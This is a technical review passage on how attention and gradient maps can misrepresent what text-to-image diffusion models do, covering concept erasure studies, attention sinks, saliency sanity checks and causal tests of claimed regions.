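A model that has lost a concept should be a hard test for attention maps, because the prompt still contains the word but the word should no longer produce the object. The easiest way to try to remove a concept is to tell the model to forget it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, wrote prompts that tell the model to forget everything about a concept such as Vincent van Gogh and then ask for a picture of him. Language models can follow some instructions of this kind, but the image models still drew Van Gogh or imitated his style.

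Zhang and colleagues measured the attention to the concept's tokens C at each denoising step s as

m(s) = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_{j in C} A_ij

where A_ij is the attention from location i to token j, and N is the number of locations. This is the average share of attention that each location gives to the concept. If two locations give "panda" 0.3 and 0.1, the attention mass is 0.2. The researchers then averaged m(s) over the steps of the run.

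The instruction lowered this average by only about 0.004. The CLIP similarity between the pictures and the concept also barely changed. Over ten concepts, with eight pictures for each type of prompt, it fell by 0.0006 on average, and it fell for only six of the ten. Tokens such as "forget" received attention, but that attention had no reliable effect on the concept.

A comparison of the prompts' text vectors suggests why. Removing the concept's tokens from the prompt lowered the similarity between its text vector and that of a plain description of the concept by 0.241, while removing the words of the instruction made little difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the concept's name dominates the text vector and that the instruction does little to suppress it.

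The attention result is not clear-cut, because the instruction repeats the concept's name, which could raise attention to the concept, and adds many other tokens, which could lower it. A small net change could therefore hide two larger ones. The generated images are better evidence that the instruction failed, although the study covers few concepts and mainly models with CLIP-style text encoders. To measure dependence, it is better to omit the concept's name altogether, because a prompt that says "without an eyepatch" still contains "eyepatch".

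### Models edited to remove a concept

Changing the model's weights works much better. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, using 5,056 prompts that combine common objects with sizes, colours and materials. The requested object appeared in about 92 per cent of the pictures before the edits and still appeared in 23 to 35 per cent after it was erased, depending on the method and on the model that checked the pictures.

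Part of this fall is general damage. The rate for objects that the edits should have preserved also dropped, from about 92 per cent to between 53 and 68 per cent. With the UCE method, the rate judged by CLIP fell by 63 percentage points for erased objects and by 25 for preserved ones. Reporting only the rate for the erased object would therefore overstate how selectively the edit broke the link between a word and its concept.

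The choice of prompts also matters. After erasure with a method called ESD, a classifier still recognised the erased object in about 8 per cent of pictures in the benchmark results that Mola and colleagues list, and in around 33 per cent in Saha and colleagues' tests. The two benchmarks use different pictures and classifiers, but the longer prompts in the second probably explain some of the gap.

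#### A map that moves to a different object

Mola and colleagues' own method, SPARE, replaces a concept instead of just suppressing it. It trains a small add-on to Stable Diffusion 1.5 so that, for example, the prompt "gas pump" produces the noise prediction the original model would make for "garbage truck". They made word maps before and after training by averaging the 16 × 16 cross-attention layers over all heads and steps. The map for "gas pump" covered the pump in the original model and the truck in the edited model.

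Both maps have a bright region on the main object, so the brightness alone doesn't show that the concept has gone. An investigator has to look at the picture to see that "gas pump" now produces a truck. Comparing the maps is still useful because they already differ at the first denoising step. The latent is still noise then, so the difference can't simply result from a truck in the picture. Mola and colleagues infer that the altered cross-attention is the main cause of the new behaviour. That is plausible, but training can also change what the word contributes once it has received attention, which the maps don't show.

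The replacement also affects how quickly the old link disappears. With "truck" as the replacement, 4 per cent of pictures still counted as gas pumps after 300 training steps. With "chain saw", whose pictures look least like those of gas pumps, the figure was 50 per cent after 300 steps and 42 per cent after 500. Counting pictures at each stage measures this loss directly.

#### Maps that fade or scatter

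*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2026) used a prompt whose target concept was nudity and drew heat maps for the corresponding word in FLUX, before and after applying several erasure methods. In the original model, the map was concentrated on the relevant part of the body. After erasure, this bright area gradually disappeared during denoising.

From this, *Erased, But Not Forgotten* concludes that all existing methods work by suppressing attention to the concept's location. The maps are weak support for such a broad claim, since they come from one prompt. The fading could also be a result of the erasure rather than its cause. If the edited model stops drawing the concept for some other reason, nothing in the picture will match the word, and the word's attention will fade anyway. SPARE's maps at the first denoising step avoid this problem because there is no object in the picture yet.

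Saha and colleagues found that erasure can either concentrate or disperse a model's attention. When erasure failed and the object still appeared in the picture, attention was scattered over irrelevant regions. In ordinary models, scattered attention seems to accompany missing objects instead, such as the building blocks that FLUX left out. A threshold that detects missing objects in ordinary models could therefore mark an object as missing after an edit when it is still present.

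#### What a blank map leaves open

A model may still be able to draw an erased concept through other inputs, even if the concept's word no longer evokes it. A blank attention map for that word is evidence only about attention to the word in that prompt, so it doesn't show that the model can no longer draw the concept.

Suppose someone edits the pirate model to erase "eyepatch". The prompt with the word might now produce an eyepatch in 5 of 100 pictures, and the word's map might be blank. If the edit changed only the response to that word, "a portrait of a pirate" could still produce an eyepatch in 60 of 100. The concept dependence would then be 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55, so mentioning an eyepatch would make one less likely. An auditor who checked only the map, or only prompts containing the word, would count the erasure as a success. To find the remaining eyepatches, the auditor would need to use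 prompts that suggest an eyepatch without naming it and count how many pictures contain one.

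## Why a map can misstate what the model did

A blank map for "eyepatch" misleads an auditor who assumes that attention to a word shows what the word did. For an ordinary word map, that assumption rests on three claims:

1. The attention weight of a word at a location measures how much the word contributes there.
2. The contribution stays at that location.
3. The contribution carries the meaning of that word and no other.

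If all three assumptions were true, the bright part of the map for "apple" would be the part of the picture that the word caused. They hold well enough for many maps to look right, but each can fail.

### Attention weight and contribution

After mixing the tokens' value vectors, a cross-attention layer multiplies the mixture by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the features that the location already has. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of an attention head as a sum with one term per token:

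y_i = Σ_j A_ij f_j, where f_j = v_j W_O

Token j contributes A_ij f_j at location i, but a word map records only A_ij. The length of f_j can easily matter more than the weight. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured attention weights and vector lengths in the language model BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator token, which marks the end of a paragraph, received very large weights but contributed little because its vectors were short. Its weight and vector length tended to cancel out, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Weights alone are therefore most misleading for special tokens and punctuation.

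Some image tokens behave the same way in models that answer questions about pictures. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention than their content seems to justify. In models with full attention, the sinks received 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image but contributed only 3 to 16 per cent of the length of the output vector. This mismatch isn't universal, since the sinks in some layers of Gemma 4 have values of ordinary size.

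The direction of the vectors matters too. Suppose "red" and "green" each have a weight of 0.3 at some location, and their vectors are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Their contributions, (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0), cancel, but both maps still show 0.3. In language models, *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that the value vectors of sinks point partly against those of other tokens, so attention to a sink can subtract from the other tokens' contributions.

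For Stable Diffusion 1.5, correcting a word map for length is simple because the text vectors don't change during generation, so within one head f_j is the same at every location and every step. Its length scales that head's map without changing the map's shape, but it does affect how much the head should count in the sum. In the earlier four-patch example, two heads gave "cat" the weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2), and a threshold of 0.4 times the maximum kept two patches. If the vectors for "cat" have lengths 0.5 and 5 in these heads, the corrected sum is (2.3, 2.1, 1.05, 1.05), and the same threshold keeps all four.

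This correction still ignores the contribution's direction and what later layers do with it. The effect on the final picture differs greatly between layers. When *Seg4Diff* disturbed the attention in layer 9 of a diffusion transformer, the model produced pictures unrelated to the prompt. Disturbing other layers mostly preserved the content and caused only minor damage. A map that adds up all layers equally doesn't reflect layer 9's greater effect.

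### Blocking the most attended tokens

The most direct test of whether attention weight indicates importance is to block the tokens with the highest weights. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, did this in Stable Diffusion 3 with 553 prompts. At every denoising step, they reduced the weight of the token that received the most attention in each head almost to zero. In the middle layer they tested, this token had received 9.5 per cent of all attention on average.

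Blocking it there changed the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt by −0.0005, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.0017 to 0.0007. Blocking the top position in three layers also had no clear effect. Blocking the top five positions in the middle layer raised CLIP similarity by only 0.0011 and lowered the score from a human-preference model by only 0.0020.

When Wu and Summa blocked the most attended tokens, the perceptual difference from the original pictures was about six times as large as when they blocked the same number of random positions. These tokens therefore affected how the pictures looked, but they were not needed to match the prompt.

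Attention to "apple" may still matter despite this result. The blocked positions were mostly near the start of the text, but Wu and Summa did not determine whether they held words, padding or special tokens. The same tokens also remained available to the model in all the other layers. Attention to content can matter a great deal, as the vanishing sofa in Park and colleagues' experiments showed, but a high weight alone is weak evidence that the image depended on the token.

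*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between where attention accumulates and what generation is sensitive to. In FLUX.1, the bottom-left corner of the image was among the five most attended positions in 18 per cent of the heads, and the eighth text position in 32 per cent. These positions, called attention sinks, stand out across many prompts, so their attention probably reflects the layout of the token sequence more than meaning. A word could therefore receive a brighter map merely because it comes eighth. Disturbing the heads with the strongest sinks changed the results more than disturbing comparison heads did, but several changes to the sink positions had limited effects.

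### Contributions move across the picture

Cross-attention adds a word's contribution at one location, and other layers then carry it elsewhere. In a U-Net, a 3 × 3 convolution on a 16 × 16 grid can carry information one cell in each direction, which is 32 pixels in a 512 × 512 picture. The denoiser contains many convolutions and runs at every step, so a contribution can travel far from where the word's attention was.

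Self-attention can carry a word's contribution across the whole picture in a single layer. Suppose "mouse" contributes 1 to the left half of a picture and nothing to the right half. If the right half then takes 30 per cent of its new content from the left, it receives 0.3 of the mouse contribution. The word map still shows zero there, because the right half's attention weight on the word was zero.

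In *SPDiffusion*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show how misdirected attention can produce a visible error in Stable Diffusion XL. Given the prompt "a jerry mouse and a ben bear are playing chess", the model drew a bear with mouse ears. The cross-attention map of "mouse" covered both animals, and the self-attention map of the bear's ear pointed to the mouse's ear, which suggests that the model copied features from the mouse to the bear. When the researchers blocked the word "mouse" in the bear's region, the bear's ear no longer drew on the mouse's, and the bear looked correct.

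The word map gives only part of this explanation, since the shape of the bear's ear seems to have come largely from another part of the picture. But blocking the word removed both its direct contribution to the bear and the self-attention link that followed from it. To find out how much each mattered, the researchers would have to cut the link between the ears but keep the word. The example also comes from a single picture, so it shows that the mechanism is plausible but not how often it causes errors.

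In diffusion transformers, joint attention lets every image patch draw on every other, so information can move between patches without convolutions. A bright patch in a word map therefore marks a place where the word's contribution entered the picture, but that contribution may have ended up somewhere else.

### One word's vector can carry another word's meaning

A map labelled "red" shows attention to the vector at the position of "red", and that vector can also contain information from other words in the prompt. Feng, He and colleagues (2022) tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*. They encoded two prompts, "a red apple" and "a green bag and a red apple". The model drew a normal red apple from the first prompt. They then replaced that prompt's word vectors with the vectors for "a red apple" from the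 longer prompt and generated the picture again from the same starting noise. The apple now had a solid green area, although the model had received no vector for the word "green".

The CLIP encoder processes text from left to right, so the encoding of "red" already contained some of the meaning of "green" when the denoiser received it. Even a perfectly accurate attention map of "red" would have shown the model using "red" in an area that turned green. Feng and colleagues suggest that the same mixing explains why "a yellow apple and red bananas" tends to produce yellow bananas. That example is less convincing because most bananas in the training pictures are probably yellow.

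The positions after the last word also carry information about the prompt. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) masked the vectors of all the words in short prompts and left the later positions unchanged, and Stable Diffusion still drew the requested dog or car. Maps of the typed words would have missed the information that produced those images. Masking any single word made little difference, but the start token was indispensable, even though it has no meaning of its own.

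Feng and colleagues similarly found that the position right after the prompt was enough to preserve a picture's general layout and meaning, though at much lower quality. These results seem to conflict with *Padding Tone*, which found that Stable Diffusion 2 and XL ignore padding. The findings probably differ because the two earlier studies count the end token as padding, and the denoiser could rely on that token's summary of the prompt while ignoring the positions after it.

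Those later positions may also be poorer copies of the summary. *STEDiff* (2026) found that the similarity between the end token and the repeated end tokens that fill the remaining positions fell much faster for complex prompts than for simple ones. Padding does affect the picture in FLUX, and *Padding Tone* found that it mostly added visual detail there. For the prompt "two dogs writing poetry", the padding alone preserved several visual features but not the act of writing poetry.

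### Attention to "yellow" without any yellow

Feng and colleagues also describe an image in which the attention map for a colour word highlighted a region where that colour did not appear. The prompt described a long narrow yellow kitchen with black and white floor tiles. In Stable Diffusion's image, some of the yellow leaked onto the floor. In the image from their modified method, StructureDiffusion, it did not, even though the map for "yellow" still slightly highlighted the floor tiles.

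StructureDiffusion encodes each noun phrase separately as well as encoding the whole prompt. It calculates one set of attention weights M from the whole prompt and applies it to several sets of values V_i, then averages the results:

O = (1 / (k + 1)) Σ_i M V_i

Here k is the number of noun phrases. This prompt has two, "A long narrow yellow kitchen" and "black and white floor tiles". When the encoder processes the second phrase on its own, the vectors for the floor words can't include information from the word "yellow". The attention weights stay much the same, so the main change is in what the floor words contribute.

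The yellow on the original floor therefore probably came through the words "floor tiles", not through attention to "yellow". Someone who had only the map would have attributed the color to the faint highlight on the tiles. Feng and colleagues conclude that inaccurate attention contributes little to the final picture, but one image and a faint highlight are too little evidence for that. The evidence also comes from the modified method, not from ordinary Stable Diffusion.

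Their own paper contains a counterexample, in which misplaced attention seems to have mattered. In a picture of a bird and a bear, the maps for "bird" covered the bird but also the bear's mouth, which looked unnatural and beak-like. Stray attention can thus be harmless in one picture and accompany a visible error in another, and the map doesn't show which case applies.

### When a word is a poor query

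A map can also fail because the model's representation of a word doesn't match what the thing looks like. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Segment What It Can Draw*, found a clear example in skin photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining moles. They passed real photographs through FLUX and used ConceptAttention to map the word "lesion" against the competing words "skin", "hair" and "ruler marking".

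One test of why the maps were poor compared directions in FLUX's internal feature space. The direction from the word "skin" to the word "lesion" had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 with the direction from real skin to real lesions, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. FLUX then generated 16 pictures of lesions and 16 of healthy skin, and the direction between these two sets had a similarity of 0.61 with the real one. FLUX's features therefore contained a useful distinction between skin and lesions, but the direction between the two words matched it poorly.

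The researchers built a segmentation method on this finding:

1. Use the word "lesion" to mark the lesions inside the generated pictures.
2. Average the features of the marked patches, and separately those of the healthy skin.
3. Improve both averages with the most lesion-like and most skin-like patches from 500 real photographs without outlines.
4. Score each patch of a new photograph by how far it lies in the direction from skin to lesion, then apply a threshold.

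They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the map and the clinician's outline, divided by the sum of the two areas:

| Method | ISIC-2018 | PH2 | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outline of the other lesions, ignoring the photograph | 0.620 | 0.642 | 0.640 |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion XL | 0.369 | 0.416 | 0.414 |
| Raw cross-attention, FLUX | 0.612 | 0.694 | 0.732 |
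| ConceptAttention, layers 14–17 | 0.549 | 0.694 | 0.683 |
| ConceptAttention, layers 9–13 | 0.706 | 0.769 | 0.785 |
| Queries from generated pictures | 0.845 | 0.877 | 0.859 |
| SLED, designed by hand for such photographs | 0.779 | 0.903 | 0.822 |

The new method outscores ConceptAttention because it uses new queries, refines them, and applies a different scoring rule. Of the individual changes, switching from the word to generated pictures raised the score most. The result was similar in Stable Diffusion 3, where the word maps scored 0.25 to 0.45 and the new method scored 0.83 to 0.87.

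Competition between words explains part of the failure. On ISIC-2018, "hair" scored higher than "lesion" on more than half of the lesion pixels. When the researchers scored "lesion" against "skin" alone, the word maps ranked patches much better, but the masks were still worse than those from generated pictures. None of the 23 words they tried came close to the direction from the generated pictures, and "hair" ranked lesion patches better than "lesion" did. Cao and colleagues stress that these measurements are correlational and don't explain why the model represents the word this way.

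The study segments real medical photographs, so it can't show whether the word "lesion" produces the lesion when FLUX generates a picture. The word maps may also work better on generated pictures, since they marked the lesions in those pictures well enough to build useful queries.

As with the earlier maps of "person", a poor map doesn't mean the model's features lack the concept, and that warning does transfer. Poor maps are probably most likely for specialised terms. In one photograph without hair, the map of "hair" highlighted a mole, much as Chefer and colleagues' map of a missing frog highlighted irrelevant areas.

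### Saturated scores and coarse grids

Gradient maps avoid some of these problems because they follow a score through the network, including the value vectors, but they have others, starting with saturation. Suppose a safety classifier turns an internal score z into a probability with the logistic function σ(z), whose gradient is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). At z = 0 the probability is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.25. At z = 6 the probability is 0.998 and the gradient is 0.0025. The maps therefore tend to be faintest for the pictures the classifier is most certain about.

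This kind of saturation dims the whole map evenly, so rescaling each map hides the effect. Using z as the target score avoids it. Saturation inside the network is harder to avoid. Suppose a classifier detects knives and computes its score as min(1, a + b), where a and b are the evidence from two knives in the picture. If a and b are both 1, the score stays at 1 when either changes slightly. Both gradients are therefore zero, and the map is blank at both knives, although they are the only reason for the high score.

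Coarse resolution also limits the maps. A 7 × 7 map of a 512 × 512 picture has cells about 73 pixels wide. In a full-length portrait, a whole hand may fit into one cell, so the map can't show which finger raised the score for "fake". Earlier layers have finer grids, but their channels respond to simpler patterns. Eshghi and colleagues warn in their review of these methods that high-resolution maps can amplify noise and that a sharp map can still be unfaithful.

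### Randomising the weights

Some gradient methods produce convincing maps that hardly depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, either layer by layer until all were random or in one layer at a time, and comparing the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't be explaining what the trained network learned.

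The function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the gradient (w₁, w₂), so if its weights change from (3, 1) to (−1, 2), the gradient explanation changes with them. An edge detector draws the same outlines whatever the network's weights are. Its map can look sensible because objects have edges, but it contains no information about the network.

A second test trains the network on shuffled labels, so that it learns no real connection between pictures and classes, and the maps should again change. According to the 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do not depend on the model's parameters or training data. Guided backpropagation passes only positive gradients back through the network, which tends to produce crisp outlines. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies these outlines by a Grad-CAM map, so the finding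 doesn't automatically apply to plain Grad-CAM.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the choice of task can distort the test. If a picture contains only one object, maps from a trained and a random network may look alike because there is nothing else to highlight. The study therefore used pictures with two objects and trained separate networks to recognise one or the other. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did ordinary backpropagation. Their maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from a random network's maps.

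The reply means that a method can fail the test because of the pictures, and that this test alone is not grounds for preferring ordinary to guided backpropagation. It doesn't dispute that a map should depend on the model. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. When *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its own model, the maps before and after were more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation.

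An image generator with randomised weights would produce no recognisable picture to map. An analyst could instead add noise to a finished picture and compute its word maps twice, once with the trained cross-attention matrices and once with random ones. If the map for "apple" kept its shape, the shape would come from the picture's features rather than anything the model had learned about the word.

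### Accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers judge maps by three standards that are easy to confuse:

| Standard | Usual test | How a map can pass and still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation accuracy | Overlap with an object's outline | A blob in the middle of the frame overlaps with most central objects |
| Human plausibility | Ratings by people | An edge detector draws sensible outlines without using the model |
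| Causal faithfulness | Change in the output after altering the highlighted cause | A map can correctly mark a cause that nobody would recognise as relevant |

ConceptAttention's maps, for example, segment objects well although its observer words have no effect on the picture.

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, measured both accuracy and faithfulness on the same maps. They trained a detector for AI-generated product photographs and applied it to 200 real photographs in which an AI tool had edited one area. To measure faithfulness, they blurred the regions of each picture in the order the map ranked them and recorded how far the detector's score fell, compared with a random map. To measure accuracy, they used average precision, which is high when the map ranks pixels in the edited area above the rest:

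| Map | Extra fall in the score, compared with a random map | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0.170 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.037, not clearly above 0 | 0.462 |
| Occlusion (hides one area at a time) | 0.176 | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout (combines attention across layers) | 0.159 | 0.360 |
| Region ensemble (the researchers' own method) | 0.155 | 0.466 |
| Pool decomposition (also their own) | 0.045 | 0.138 |
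| Grad-CAM for transformers | 0.006, not clearly above 0 | 0.112 |

The blob located the edits with nearly the best accuracy, without using the detector at all. Occlusion had a much larger effect on the score but was far less accurate. Pool decomposition was more faithful than the random map but less accurate. Ranking the maps by accuracy would therefore have been a poor guide to their faithfulness, and vice versa.

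No variant of Grad-CAM showed a clear advantage over the random map, but this result doesn't show that the method fails in general, because the detector uses a transformer, for which "Grad-CAM" can mean many different calculations. The ranking of the maps also depends on the detector. With an earlier version of the detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited pictures as real, no map had a measurable advantage over a random one. Kuturin and colleagues attribute this to saturation, since the detector's score barely changed with the picture.

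The detector study did not include human ratings of the maps, but its results show why a faithful map might look implausible. The first model scored 0.9999 on a measure that combines precision and recall, but its score fell to 0.7254 once the generated pictures were saved in the same file format as the real ones. Much of its success had come from recognising traces of file compression. A faithful map of that model would have highlighted those traces, probably all over the frame, and most people would have dismissed it as noise. A map that highlighted the product in the picture would have looked more plausible but misstated what the model had relied on.

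### Testing a claimed region

A claim that a region mattered is a claim about what would happen if the region were different, so the way to check it is to change the region. For a classifier map, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, define two measures for a set of regions S:

sufficiency = f(picture with only S kept)

necessity = 1 − f(picture with S removed)

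where f is the classifier's output between 0 and 1, and a baseline image fills the missing areas. Suppose a picture with a knife scores 0.9 for "unsafe". If the knife alone scores 0.8 and the picture without it scores 0.3, its sufficiency is 0.8 and its necessity 0.7.

A region can be sufficient to keep the score high without being necessary, as with either knife in the two-knife example. Removing one knife at a time would suggest that neither matters, so the analyst has to remove both together. This is why Gu and colleagues search for combinations of regions instead of adding up their individual scores.

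Painting over the finished apple doesn't test a word map, because the map concerns how the generator made the picture. The analyst has to intervene during generation:

1. Generate a picture of "a red apple on a wooden table" and mark the region that the map assigns to "apple".
2. Repeat the run with the same seed, but block attention to "apple" inside that region at every layer and step.
3. Repeat it again with "apple" blocked in an equally large region elsewhere.
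4. Repeat it once more with another word blocked inside the claimed region.
5. Do this for many seeds and count the apples, recording whether each one is inside the region.

With 100 seeds, the invented results might look like this:

| Word blocked during generation | Apple in the claimed region | Apple anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 95 |
| "Apple", in the claimed region | 30 | 52 |
| "Apple", in an equal area elsewhere | 87 | 89 |
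| "Wooden", in the claimed region | 90 | 91 |

Blocking "apple" in the claimed region removes the apple there 57 percentage points more often than blocking the word elsewhere. That would be good evidence that the word acts through this region. In 22 pictures, the apple appears in a different place, so both columns are necessary. The 30 apples that remain could come from the end token, from traces of "apple" in the words "wooden table", or from features that spread in from outside the region.

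The test has a confound, because the altered input may be unlike anything the model was trained on. Blocking "apple" where it had half of the attention doubles the weights of all the other tokens there, while blocking it where it had only 2 per cent hardly changes them. The apple might disappear because the model received a strange mixture of signals, not because it lost the word. Blocking the word in an equal area elsewhere doesn't fully control for this, since it disturbs the weights much less. A fairer control would block other tokens that had about the same total attention in the claimed region.

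Replacement usually disrupts the model less than deletion. The analyst can leave the attention weights unchanged and, inside the region, replace the value vector of "apple" with that of "pear". A pear on a wooden table is an ordinary picture, so the model stays closer to the kinds of images it was trained on. If pears appear in the region and the rest of the scene stays the same, damage to the model is unlikely to explain the change. Wu and Summa tested their sinks both by blocking attention and by replacing value vectors, and the two methods led to the same conclusion.

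Classifier tests have the same problem, because a grey or blurred patch may look unnatural enough to change the score by itself. Retraining the classifier on altered pictures gets it used to such patches, but the result then applies to the retrained classifier. An inpainting model fills the gap more naturally, but the filling is AI-generated, which can affect the score of a detector of AI-generated images. Comparing several fillings is therefore the safest approach. When Kuturin and colleagues changed the filling from a blur to the average colour in tests on their earlier detector, the measured advantage of a whole family of maps became a disadvantage.
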